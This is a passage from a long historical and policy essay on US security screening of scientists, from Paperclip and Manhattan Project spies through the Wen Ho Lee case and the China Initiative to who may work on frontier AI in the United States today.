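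Fort Monmouth shows the contrast within a single laboratory. At least 50 Paperclip specialists worked there between 1947 and 1962. One was Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer whose wartime department had supplied the German forces with fuses for bombs and shells. He came to New Jersey in March 1947, before a German court had finished examining his conduct under the Nazis, and the court later dropped the case because he was absent. He gained permanent residence in 1952 and eventually became the laboratory's chief scientist. In 1953 the Army was suspending other engineers at the fort for reasons such as membership in a union local it considered suspect.

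One can reasonably argue that security justified treating the two groups differently. A clearance is a judgment about whether someone is likely to leak secrets, and by 1947 there was no Nazi government to receive them. The Soviet Union, however, had recruited spies through communist networks. By the 1950s the programme's screeners were looking mainly for communist connections among the Germans and Austrians too, and from 1955 they used lie detectors.

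The argument fails, however, if officials were judging character, as the Atomic Energy Commission said it was doing in Oppenheimer's case. A system that demanded "exemplary standards" of him could not consistently overlook service in the SS. In practice, officials weighed a person's usefulness against the chance that he would help the Soviet Union or its allies, and treated other wrongdoing as secondary.

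Even on those terms, officials treated Qian oddly. The Army had accepted Ziegler before it fully trusted him, and it kept him in military custody, had an officer report on his behaviour and checked his private letters until it was satisfied. Qian had already worked on American military research for years, and officials thought him too valuable to let go. Yet they restricted him for about five years, more than twice as long as Ziegler's probation, and never gave him a way to earn back his clearance.

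## Did the exclusions stop spies, and what did they cost?

The screening removed a few people who were helping the Soviet Union, but it let in at least five spies, including the one who did the most damage. There is good evidence of espionage against only two of the scientists who were refused or removed in the best-known cases. Many of the others suffered serious harm. Nobody seems to have measured the harm to American physics as a whole, though it was probably small compared with the growth that government money brought.

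### Five spies with clearances

*Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identifies four Soviet spies at wartime Los Alamos. A fifth spy, George Koval, worked at Oak Ridge and at a secret laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. The public learned about Theodore Hall only in 1995, Koval in 2007 and Oscar Seborer in 2019, so there may be others.

| Spy | Wartime post | What the checks missed or discounted | What exposed him |
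|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theorist with the British mission, Los Alamos | Communist Party membership in Germany | Decoded cables, then his own confession, 1949–50 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist, Los Alamos | Left-wing student circle at Harvard | Decoded cables, 1950; never charged |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist, Los Alamos | Membership of the Young Communist League | His courier's confession, 1950 |
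| Oscar Seborer | Army electrical technician, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | A family of communists | An FBI informant, 1954–55 |
| George Koval | Army radiation monitor, Oak Ridge and Dayton | Soviet citizenship and eight years in the Soviet Union | An FBI investigation of someone else, 1954 |

Four of the five were Americans by birth, so the Army's extra checks on recent immigrants would not have applied to them. Three were soldiers with technical jobs, not theoretical physicists, the group that later alarmed Congress.

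British officials vouched for Fuchs, and Groves took their word. The British had a 1934 report from the German consul in Bristol that Fuchs was a communist, but they discounted it, partly because it came from Nazi officials. Another clue emerged after a code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa defected in September 1945 and Canada began rounding up spies. Fuchs's name was in a notebook among the papers in that case, but according to Time's *SPIES*, nobody saw the significance for a long time. The Atomic Energy Commission was still accepting British clearances for British staff when a London court convicted Fuchs in March 1950.

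Koval was a trained officer of Soviet military intelligence, and an ordinary background check might well have stopped him. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932, and returned in 1940 under his real name. When the Army drafted him, he said his parents were dead and invented jobs to cover the missing years. The CIA (2021), in a review of Ann Hagedorn's biography of Koval, says nobody did more than "the most cursory background check". He received a top-secret clearance and a job measuring radiation, which took him all over Oak Ridge by jeep.

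In the 1950s Koval's old neighbours told the FBI that he had talked openly about his communist beliefs as a boy. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, his Army classmates noticed that he never seemed to do any homework (he already had a degree from Moscow) and that he smoked his cigarettes down to his fingertips, as people did in Eastern Europe. The article suggests that counterintelligence officers missed him partly because they were looking for German agents.

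OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a Department of Energy history, concludes that security officials kept the bomb secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. They tried hard. The Army's own account, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes an agent who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to watch suspects.

### How codebreakers found them

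Venona, the American project to read Soviet intelligence cables sent between 1940 and 1948, produced most of the evidence that exposed the Los Alamos spies. A Soviet clerk turned each message into numbers with a codebook, then added random numbers from a printed pad. Nobody can break such a message if the clerk uses each page of the pad only once. But in 1942 the Soviet printers duplicated some of the pages. American codebreakers found pairs of messages that shared a page and subtracted one from the other. This cancelled out the random numbers and left the difference between the two sets of codebook numbers, from which they could slowly work out the messages.

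The cables named spies by codename, so investigators had to match clues in the text to a person's movements and work. They identified Fuchs in August 1949. The government would not use the cables in court, because that would have revealed the codebreaking to Moscow, so it needed a confession. Fuchs confessed in January 1950. His confession led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold, and Gold led the FBI to Greenglass. Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and he stayed free.

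The codebreakers overestimated their success. On 22 August 1950, AFSA, the military agency then in charge of the project, reported that the FBI had identified and arrested "all major figures" in the atomic spy ring (AFSA, 1950). But Hall was still free, and Seborer was working for the Navy.

### What the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The historian David Holloway thinks stolen secrets saved it months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, wrote during the war that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research". Gordon Dean, then chairman of the AEC, estimated that Fuchs alone had saved the Soviets one to two years, according to the November 1950 newspaper article *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. FAS cites estimates that all the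 spies together saved them about two years.

The Soviet test came almost four years earlier than American experts had expected, according to the historian Houghton. That gap is a poor measure of how much espionage helped, because the forecasters may also have underestimated Soviet scientists and industry. Kurchatov knew from Fuchs which route the Americans had taken, but he still needed uranium, and better information could not have produced the ore any faster. The New York Review of Books reports that the Soviet government obtained it from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and from new mines in Central Asia worked by prisoners.

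Fuchs was probably the most useful of the five. He had helped to develop the plutonium bomb and knew as much about it as anyone. Seborer had only a limited view of the project, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021). Koval's importance is harder to judge. In 2007 the Russian defence ministry's newspaper credited him with supplying the "recipe" for the first Soviet bomb's initiator, the small device that starts the chain reaction. But Fuchs had described the initiator too, and the newspaper was then celebrating Koval's posthumous medal.

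### Whom did the officials stop?

The Army did remove two men who were helping Soviet intelligence. Clarence Hiskey, the Chicago chemist, was working with Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer. Agents saw them meet, and a secret search of Adams's New York apartment in 1944 turned up notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. A hidden microphone recorded Joseph Weinberg, the Berkeley physicist, agreeing to supply information. In both cases the decisive evidence came from watching Soviet officers and party officials, rather than from the scientist's answers on a form.

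There is no comparable evidence against David Bohm, Rossi Lomanitz, Bernard Peters, Frank Oppenheimer or Edward Condon, or against the refugees Fermi, Szilard and Einstein. Soviet records suggest that Robert Oppenheimer never spied, and investigators found no stolen secrets in Qian Xuesen's luggage. Some of these men lied about their politics, which is a legitimate reason to doubt their reliability. But as far as anyone can now tell, officials who expected them to be spies were wrong.

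Admitting spies did more damage to national security than excluding loyal scientists. In 1943 the Army kept Bohm out of Los Alamos because of his communist ties. Fuchs, who had been a Communist Party member in Germany and was already passing secrets, arrived there the next year.

### The case for screening communists

Defenders of the screening can reply that there was too little of it. All five spies were communists or sympathisers, and Soviet officers found several of them through friends and relatives in the movement. Julius Rosenberg, for example, recruited Greenglass, his wife's brother. Seborer belonged to a group organised by a communist lawyer who worked for the Soviet trading company in New York. If the Army had known each man's politics and acted on them, it would have kept out all five.

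Screening may also have put off spies who never applied, though such deterrence normally leaves no record. Koval's case is a partial exception. In 1946 his employer in Dayton offered him a civilian job that would have let him go on stealing secrets, but he turned it down. According to the CIA, security checks were tightening and he knew that a new one would probably uncover his lies. Seborer's behaviour fits the same pattern. In 1947 Moscow wanted him back at Los Alamos. He applied for a civilian post there in May but withdrew a month later, and nobody knows why. By then the law required an FBI investigation of anyone given access to atomic secrets.

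No Soviet source as good as Fuchs has come to light in the American weapons laboratories of the 1950s. Tighter screening may be part of the reason, but other things had also changed. Elizabeth Bentley, who had worked for Soviet intelligence in the United States, defected in late 1945, forcing the KGB to shut down many of its networks. According to Klehr and Haynes, the KGB complained in 1947 that Hall, Greenglass and Seborer had all moved to other jobs. They had simply left when the war ended.

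Seborer's later career is the screeners' best claim to a success, because rules about communist associations pushed a real spy out of secret work. He went to work on sonar at a Navy laboratory in Connecticut, and in August 1949 his commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk. A review board overturned the recommendation three weeks later. He moved to a Navy office in Washington, where an officer who had known him in Connecticut reported him again. He was the only man in his unit without a clearance when he resigned in June 1951, and he left the country in July.

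They had done so without anyone suspecting that he was a spy. His file listed communist associations, as did the files of hundreds of people who had never met a Soviet officer. His brother Stuart, whom Klehr and Haynes also place in the spy group, had a similar record and talked his way through an Army loyalty hearing in 1949. When an informant told the FBI about Oscar's espionage, the bureau checked whether it could be blamed for the delay. It decided that it was "not vulnerable", because the earlier investigations had found communist connections but no sign of spying.

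### The arithmetic of rare spies

Even a fairly good test for spies will flag mostly innocent people if spies are very rare. Suppose that officials screen 100,000 people, 10 of whom are spies, with a test that catches half the spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. Officials would catch 5 spies and exclude about 1,000 innocent people, or 200 for every spy caught.

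The invented 1% is close to the real figure. About 0.8% of the people investigated for the AEC by the end of 1950 left under suspicion or failed to get a clearance. Some of them were poor risks for reasons other than spying, such as drinking, so not every refusal of a non-spy was a mistake.

The result changes completely if the test is used on a group in which spying is common.

| People tested | Spies among them | Spies caught | Innocent people refused | Chance that a person refused is a spy |
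|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 5 | about 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | about 10 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 9 | 85% |

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through the same problem for lie detectors. Its example has 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in practice. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, they would also flag roughly 1,600 innocent employees. The council found that the share of spies in the group matters far more than the accuracy of the test, and that the same is true of any screening method of similar accuracy. It also warned that managers who trust such a test may relax their other precautions. The Americans made a similar mistake when they relied on Britain's clearance of Fuchs.

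The lower rows of the table offer some support for the screening. If most spies were communists, officials could make far fewer mistakes by looking among communists, provided they had further evidence to separate the spies from the rest, such as a recorded conversation or a false statement about eight years in the Soviet Union. Being a communist wouldn't separate them, because everyone in the group is one.

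Officials could instead refuse every known communist. If all 10 spies were among 1,000 known communists, a ban would stop all 10 but also exclude 990 innocent people. That would stop twice as many spies as the original test, with about the same number of wrongful refusals. These figures are therefore consistent with banning party members from weapons work, and may even support it.

It is a strong argument against extending suspicion to members' friends, relatives and fellow trade unionists, as officials did next. If the suspect group grows from 1,000 people to 10,000 but contains the same 10 spies, a ban excludes 999 innocent people for each spy. Spies were also unusually likely to stay off the membership lists. The lawyer who ran Oscar Seborer's group advised Oscar's brother Max never to join the party formally.

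Missing a spy can do more harm than refusing an innocent physicist. The congressional committee on atomic energy thought Fuchs had done "greater damage" than any other spy in history, and a government might reasonably refuse 200 physicists to stop one person like him. This argument is strongest for the few jobs that involve the most dangerous secrets. Dean thought only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb. Investigators could have checked 150 people closely and made far fewer mistakes than they did by checking hundreds of thousands. Congress and the agencies also extended loyalty tests to fellowships and open research, where there was no secret to steal, so each refusal did harm without improving security.

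### What happened to the people

Most of the evidence about the harm the exclusions did is testimony, which is good evidence of what happened to particular people but not of how much science the country lost.

The historian Schrecker writes in *Protecting the Myth of the Ivory Tower* that only a few of the professors dismissed in the Red Scare found new academic posts. The others, shut out of universities for nearly ten years, emigrated or gave up scholarship. People in secret work who lost their clearance often lost their jobs too. According to *Blacklists and Other Economic Sanctions*, most firings followed either a denied clearance or a refusal to cooperate with an investigating committee.

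Loyalty investigations could also harm people who passed them. *The Social Origins of the Second Red Scare in the United States* describes tens of thousands of civil servants who went through long investigations and tried to keep them secret because of the stigma. Counts of dismissals leave out those who were cleared.

The exclusions also hurt people whom nobody suspected. In Physics Today's *Berkeley loyalty oath tested politics fear not loyalty*, a former graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania recalls that his intended thesis adviser left for Oak Ridge in about 1949. The department chairman, Gaylord Harnwell, told the student not to worry because the department had hired Gian Carlo Wick. Then the trustees blocked Wick because he had refused the California oath. The student lost almost a year and wrote his thesis with someone else.

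A few refusals could also worry a whole profession. The Public Health Service cut off fewer than thirty scientists, but in *Kicking Joe McCarthy Out of the Lab* the biochemist Edsall remembers rumours of the cases spreading through a meeting of thousands of researchers in April 1954. None of them could know how rare the cases were or what the victims had done.

The spies also bear some responsibility for the harm the exclusions did. Within months of Fuchs's exposure in Britain, Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked with Fermi, disappeared. He turned up years later in the Soviet Union. *Bruno Touschek in Glasgow. The making of a theoretical physicist* (2020) reports that these events badly hurt the prospects of other foreign scientists in Britain, including Touschek, an Austrian theorist with no sympathy for the Soviet Union.

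### How much physics was lost?

No quantitative study appears to have compared the scientific output of physicists dismissed in the McCarthy years with that of similar colleagues who kept their jobs. The nearest equivalent, *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression*, is about Hollywood. It uses records of films and careers from 1930 to 1970 to compare how the careers of accused people changed with how other people's changed over the same period (a method called difference-in-differences). Accused actors and screenwriters suffered a setback that lasted a decade or more. Dismissed professors described similar setbacks, but the Hollywood result may not apply to physics, partly because theorists need little equipment to keep working. Bohm published an important reinterpretation of quantum mechanics in 1952, after Princeton had let him go.

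Germany shows the harm such losses can do. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwanted scholars, including eleven past or future Nobel laureates, and the departments that lost their best scientists became less productive. But Germany lost a much larger share of its leading physicists than the United States did. For America, Schrecker counts about a hundred academics across all subjects.

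It is even harder to count the people who avoided the field. Livingston's small 1954 survey recorded graduate students' reservations about jobs that needed a clearance, but not how many acted on them. Better data exist for the recent tensions with China. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes during that period.

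American physics grew faster than it ever had, despite whatever losses the exclusions caused. New doctorates multiplied in the late 1940s as the investigations spread. In *Science in the McCarthy Period*, the historian Badash lists the period's achievements, including hydrogen bombs, intercontinental missiles, satellites and the big accelerators at Stanford, Berkeley and Brookhaven. He finds it paradoxical that the government punished scientists who were serving it so well.

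This success does not show that the exclusions were harmless, because we can't observe how physics would have done with the same money and no loyalty tests. The money certainly made a large difference. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that universities produced fewer doctorates and less research after the military cut its support for university research in the 1970s. Funding on the scale of the 1950s could therefore have hidden a good deal of harm from the exclusions.

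Panofsky left Berkeley for Stanford over the oath, and other American universities hired several of the theorists Berkeley lost. The country therefore lost much less than Berkeley did, though it did lose Bohm, Peters and Qian.

The effect on advice may have been more serious, because one adviser can matter more to a government than many research papers. After the Oppenheimer decision, a physicist who doubted the case for a new weapon had a reason to keep quiet. Most American physicists went on taking military money or working on weapons, as Physics World points out, so the government still had plenty of experts to consult, but nobody can know how many objections they withheld.

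## How did suspicion move from communists to Chinese-born scientists?

By the late 1990s the Soviet Union had collapsed, and few officials still cared whether a physicist had once been a communist. Investigators looked instead at scientists' ties to other countries, above all China, including where they had travelled, whom they had hosted and who else was paying them. This was not entirely new, since the government had stopped Qian Xuesen and other Chinese scientists from leaving the United States in the 1950s. But in 1950 a relative in a hostile country counted against a scientist only if the scientist's own views were also suspect. Scientists could also leave a suspect organisation more easily than they could escape suspicion based on their birthplace or family.

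### The leak and the suspect

In 1995 a group of weapons designers working for the Department of Energy concluded that China had obtained some secret American data on nuclear weapons, but they established only a limited leak. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, newspapers went further in early 1999, reporting that China may have acquired the design of the W88, a modern submarine-launched warhead, in the 1980s.

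The department's intelligence office then looked for the source, with one of its own investigators and an agent on loan from the FBI. In May 1996 it told the FBI that the most logical suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen at Los Alamos. In *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, the Justice Department's Attorney General's Review Team later examined how the office had reached that conclusion. The team wrote that Lee had access to secrets, had twice travelled to China and met nuclear scientists there, and was already the subject of a preliminary FBI inquiry. His wife, Sylvia, who also worked at the laboratory, had hosted Chinese delegations. He had also telephoned another scientist suspected of espionage.

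The review team thought these were good reasons to investigate Lee, but not to investigate him alone. The Energy Department's investigator had misunderstood an answer about dates and struck the whole Livermore laboratory off his list. Someone removed another suspect without explanation. A senior FBI agent in Albuquerque later called the department's report "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be three hundred suspects. But the FBI had already opened a full investigation of the Lees and nobody else.

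Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence officer at Los Alamos, said investigators had targeted Lee because of his ethnicity. Daniel Bruno, the investigator who had named Lee, denied this in an interview (Loeb 2000, *Ethnicity No Factor in Spy Case, Prober Says*). The review team agreed with Bruno. It found a June 1995 plan to start with American citizens "of Chinese heritage", on the grounds that China preferred to recruit ethnic Chinese as spies, but nobody had carried it out. The investigators had instead searched everyone's files for access to the warhead data, travel to China and contact with Chinese visitors.

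This finding does not settle the matter. Selecting files by travel to China and friendships with Chinese visitors would pick out many Chinese-born scientists without any sorting by ethnicity. Even if China did prefer to recruit ethnic Chinese, nearly all ethnic Chinese scientists would still be innocent, as nearly all communists had been in the 1940s.

The investigation also failed to protect any secrets. The Attorney General's Review Team called it "deeply and fundamentally flawed". To avoid alerting Lee, the FBI at first insisted that he keep his access, including to a vault of 50,000 classified documents. In August 1997 Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, told the Energy Department that the investigation no longer required Lee to keep his access. The department did nothing for more than a year, and in 1997 Lee copied more weapons secrets onto a tape.

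### Fifty-nine counts and one plea

In March 1999 Lee agreed to let the FBI search his office, and the search eventually led to his prosecution. Two days later, agents interrogated him and made threatening references to electrocution, which is how the government had executed Julius Rosenberg. The laboratory fired him that month.

In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. None was for espionage (Congressional Research Service, 2000), but 39 came under the Atomic Energy Act and carried a possible life sentence. Judge James Parker refused bail after prosecutors told him that releasing Lee on any conditions would endanger the country. Lee went into solitary confinement, with one hour a week to see his family.

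On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count. He admitted using an unsecured computer to copy a secret file onto a tape and knowingly keeping the tape where he was not allowed to have it. Prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts, and Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served. The judge told him "I sincerely apologize to you, Dr. Lee" for the "unfair manner" of his detention, according to ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*.

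Parker apologized for how the government had held Lee, but he did not call him innocent. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), Parker said Lee had committed a serious crime, deserved punishment and might have lost at trial. But he said the executive branch had "led astray" the court over bail. He could not understand why prosecutors had called Lee an extreme danger for nine months and then agreed to free him almost without restrictions. He noted that they agreed to this shortly before they were due to hand over a large volume of documents for Parker to review.

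Freeh defended the plea bargain in his *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case*, saying it offered the best chance of finding out what had happened to the copied files because Lee had to answer questions about them under oath. Lee had given the government good reason to worry about security, but nobody proved that he had passed anything to China. The FBI had widened its search for the original leak beyond Los Alamos in April 1999, and by the time of the plea it was looking mainly at the Pentagon and its contractors.

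### The advisory board's verdict on the laboratories

While the FBI was investigating Lee, President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine security at the weapons laboratories. A panel led by Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months. Its report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), concluded that the Energy Department had the worst record on secrecy that panel members had ever encountered.

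The panel had plenty of evidence of poor security. Designs for advanced nuclear weapons had once turned up on library shelves open to the public at Los Alamos. Inspectors had warned in 1986 that a user at one weapons laboratory could move secret files to the open part of the computer system without detection, which is close to what Lee later did. About 7,600 foreign scientists visited the weapons laboratories in 1998, a third of them from countries the department considered sensitive. The department had nevertheless relaxed its background checks as the number of visitors grew.

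The panel still wanted the laboratories to keep using immigrant scientists. It traced the laboratories' reliance on foreign talent to the Manhattan Project and gave recent examples, such as three Chinese citizens and a Hungarian at Oak Ridge who had won a major supercomputing prize. Most of the failures it described involved computers, record-keeping and managers who ignored warnings, so the department could have fixed them without judging anyone by their origins.

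The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also thought politicians had exaggerated the damage, complaining that "possible damage has been minted as probable disaster". According to the Arms Control Association, a congressional committee under Christopher Cox had reported in May 1999 that poor security allowed China to acquire secrets about seven types of American warhead. The board broadly accepted the intelligence agencies' assessment of the damage, but found that the evidence did not prove who had leaked what.

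### Who stopped applying

Los Alamos was losing recruits even before Lee's indictment. *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Wilhelmy, 1999) presented the views of the laboratory's Fellows, a group of senior scientists. That February the laboratory had chosen five people, all foreign nationals, for its most prestigious postdoctoral fellowships. Three declined, including the top two, who told their sponsors they did so because of the situation at the laboratory. The three came from Russia, China and India, so new restrictions on foreigners probably mattered more to them than Lee's case did. The laboratory could not always replace such people with Americans. One advertisement for a nuclear materials researcher drew 24 applicants, none of them American citizens.

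The Energy Department sent a Task Force Against Racial Profiling to its laboratories. Employees told the task force that managers and co-workers were questioning the loyalty of Asian American staff, and that security briefings had repeatedly accused Chinese students of spying. Many feared that talented people would leave or stay away. The task force's *Final Report* (2000) took these fears seriously but acknowledged that clear evidence was not yet available.

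In early 2000 two Asian American academic organisations urged scientists not to apply to the weapons laboratories. Iris Chang wrote, in a book passage quoted by Seton Hall University, that no Chinese graduate students applied for the top Los Alamos fellowships that February. Before the Lee case, about half of the ten finalists would have been ethnic Chinese. Chang was comparing applicants with finalists, and for a single year, but a fall from several to none is hard to dismiss. CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs* reported a Los Alamos manager as saying that the boycott had greatly hurt the hiring of Asian Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Case's Legacy Is Distrust in Scientific Community* also reported early retirements and transfers.

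The damage seems to have been worst at the weapons laboratories. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, John Hamre, who led a commission on science and security at the Department of Energy, reports that foreign students rose from 16% to 19% of total staff at the department's unclassified laboratories between 1996 and 2000. The department imposed its new security rules on those laboratories too, which Hamre thought harmed morale for little benefit. He compared the department's secrets to small islands in an ocean of open science, and wanted it to guard the islands well rather than protect the whole ocean.

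### The China Initiative

In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage and trade-secret theft for China's benefit. Prosecutors were also told to look for university researchers whom China had drawn into passing on technology. China was paying scientists abroad to take part-time posts through schemes such as the Thousand Talents Plan, and some of these scientists were also receiving American government grants. By 2020 the FBI said it was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours.

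The Justice Department prosecuted at least 150 people in 77 cases, according to a December 2021 MIT Technology Review analysis summarised in AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn*. Only about a fifth of the cases concerned economic espionage, and just three alleged that secrets had reached Chinese agents. About three-quarters had produced no conviction by the time of the analysis, though many were still open. About 30% involved academics accused of hiding Chinese partners or funding. Prosecutors had indicted some 20 US-based academics but formally accused only one of stealing secrets, The Wire China reports.

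Andrew Lelling, a former federal prosecutor in Boston, said there were many cases about undisclosed ties because espionage cases take longer to investigate. That is a reasonable explanation for the early numbers. But leaving a Chinese post off a grant form is a different offence from stealing a secret, and much of the research in these cases was meant for publication.

Two of the disclosure cases failed. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go to trial under the initiative. Prosecutors said he had hidden a post at a Chinese university while doing research for NASA. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him. The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* says the prosecution was fiercely criticized for relying on false evidence. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested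 in January 2021 over ties he had not listed in an application to the Energy Department. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after learning that the department had not required him to list them.

Other cases support the officials' concern. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to Pentagon investigators about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. Lieber was born in the United States, so a search for Chinese-born scientists would have missed him. In November 2021 another jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal aircraft-engine technology from American companies. He received a 20-year sentence. Xiaorong You, a former Coca-Cola chemist, was also convicted of economic espionage, over coatings for drinks cans. The last two cases concerned companies' trade secrets, which the initiative was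 originally meant to protect.

A study for the Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans, covered economic espionage prosecutions from 1996 to 2020, so most of its cases came before the initiative. It found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to face charges under the Economic Espionage Act and significantly less likely to be convicted, according to MIT Technology Review. The lower conviction rate is consistent with prosecutors charging them on weaker evidence, although defendants who stayed abroad could also have lowered it.

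The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, said his review had found no evidence of bias. But he thought grouping cases under that name had encouraged a harmful belief that the department treated people with ties to China differently. He also wanted a broader approach that covered countries such as Russia and Iran. The department dropped the name and returned to its original emphasis on economic espionage and trade secrets, according to ASEE Prism (2022). In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 to create a similar programme, the "CCP Initiative", but the Senate did not pass the bill.

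### Fear, output and departures

The best-known survey of the initiative's effects reached about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* reports that about 61% had thought about leaving the country, and that 45% of those who had previously won federal grants now avoided applying for them. An Asian American scholars' group distributed the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. The survey also had no comparison group of other scientists, many of whom might have considered leaving for different reasons.

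Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, who also recorded the fall in Chinese students entering American doctoral programmes, estimated from publication records that ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2 to 6% less productive relative to their colleagues as tensions grew. The effect is modest, and it cannot all be due to the initiative, because the data start in 2016, before the initiative began. Tighter visa rules and the trade dispute came at about the same time.

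Scientists who think about leaving may still stay. Of about 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87% were still in the United States in 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment for International Peace figures cited by Military Times. The larger change may be among people who never come. Among China-educated authors at a leading AI conference, about 30% were still in China in 2019, compared with 68% in 2025. Better jobs in China probably explain part of that rise.

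In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, a former White House official responsible for research security argues that a researcher who is refused a government grant because of foreign ties still has the idea and now has a reason to seek support elsewhere, possibly from a rival government. Lieber took a post in Shenzhen in 2025, though by then he had a criminal conviction as well as trouble with grants.

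### Screening by computer

The Pentagon funds much university research that is open to publication, and its rules require officials to check what researchers disclose about foreign funding and posts. In May 2025, its inspector general reported that two staff were overseeing more than 27,000 research awards. About 80% of the Air Force transactions the inspectors sampled lacked documents that could reveal troubling relationships.

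In September 2025 a House committee reported that the Pentagon had subsidised 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to find tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring" and to create a shared database of grants. It also ordered a year-long assessment of the damage from selected projects, including some that the committee had flagged with the help of AI.

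University representatives found mistakes in the committee's work. The committee had named a state laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, and that essay had no American authors or federal money. The committee had also counted a paper by an author linked to China's military as Pentagon-funded because the paper cited research the American military had paid for. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities said that China Initiative investigators had made the same kinds of error, such as treating co-authors as if they had shared data, and that software trained on publication records could repeat them.

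David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that vets people for clearances, thinks the volume of research makes automation necessary, but he wants human analysts to judge each researcher's intent. That would take more than two people, because if a tool wrongly flagged only 1% of 27,000 awards, analysts would have to investigate about 270 false alarms as well as any real cases.

The Pentagon says the tools will support human reviewers, and its rules say that co-authorship with someone in China is not enough by itself to deny funding. But it will not disclose the criteria or how it weighs them. The Atomic Energy Commission published its criteria in 1949, so physicists could at least read what might count against them.

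## Who may work on frontier AI in the United States today?

As of December 2026, an American AI company can hire almost anyone who has the right to work in the country. Its researchers need a security clearance only if they handle government secrets, and no law keeps Chinese citizens out of the leading companies. The main limit is export law, which can restrict what a foreign employee may see. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to cut Anthropic's foreign staff off from the company's two newest models, without accusing any employee of wrongdoing.

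### Who does the work

In July 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study that identified 217 leading AI researchers in the United States. It found that 70% were born or educated abroad. Fifty came from China, 14 from India, ten from Britain and nine from Taiwan. CSET chose them for their publications between 2010 and 2021, so the list is weighted towards professors. About three-quarters had worked at universities, and most were late in their careers or retired. The 70% figure is good evidence of how much immigrants have contributed to American AI, but it is a poor guide to who trains models today.

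Data from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, give a better idea of younger researchers. The think tank MacroPolo sampled the conference's authors in 2019 and 2022 and sorted them by where they took their first degree. Among top researchers at American institutions, the share educated in China rose from 27% to 38%, and the share educated in the United States rose from 31% to 37%, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. The share educated elsewhere fell from 42% to 25%, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*.

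MacroPolo's 38% includes researchers at universities and is based on where people studied, so it may count some who have been American citizens for years. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, misreported it in October 2026 as the share of Chinese staff in American AI labs.

In the newest figures, half of the researchers presenting at the 2025 conference had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which cites an analysis by The Economist. But these figures include researchers wherever they now work, and most of those educated in China stay there.

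AI companies do not publish their employees' nationalities, so the evidence is patchy. In June 2025, Meta announced a laboratory to build superintelligence and named 11 researchers who were joining it. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) reports that immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of 42 leading American AI start-ups.

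Most of the Chinese researchers already in the country have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) found that 87 researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's sample had stayed, of whom 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. Only ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, but several of them became important. Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China in 2023 and founded Moonshot AI. American start-ups now build products on its Kimi models.

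### The national programmes

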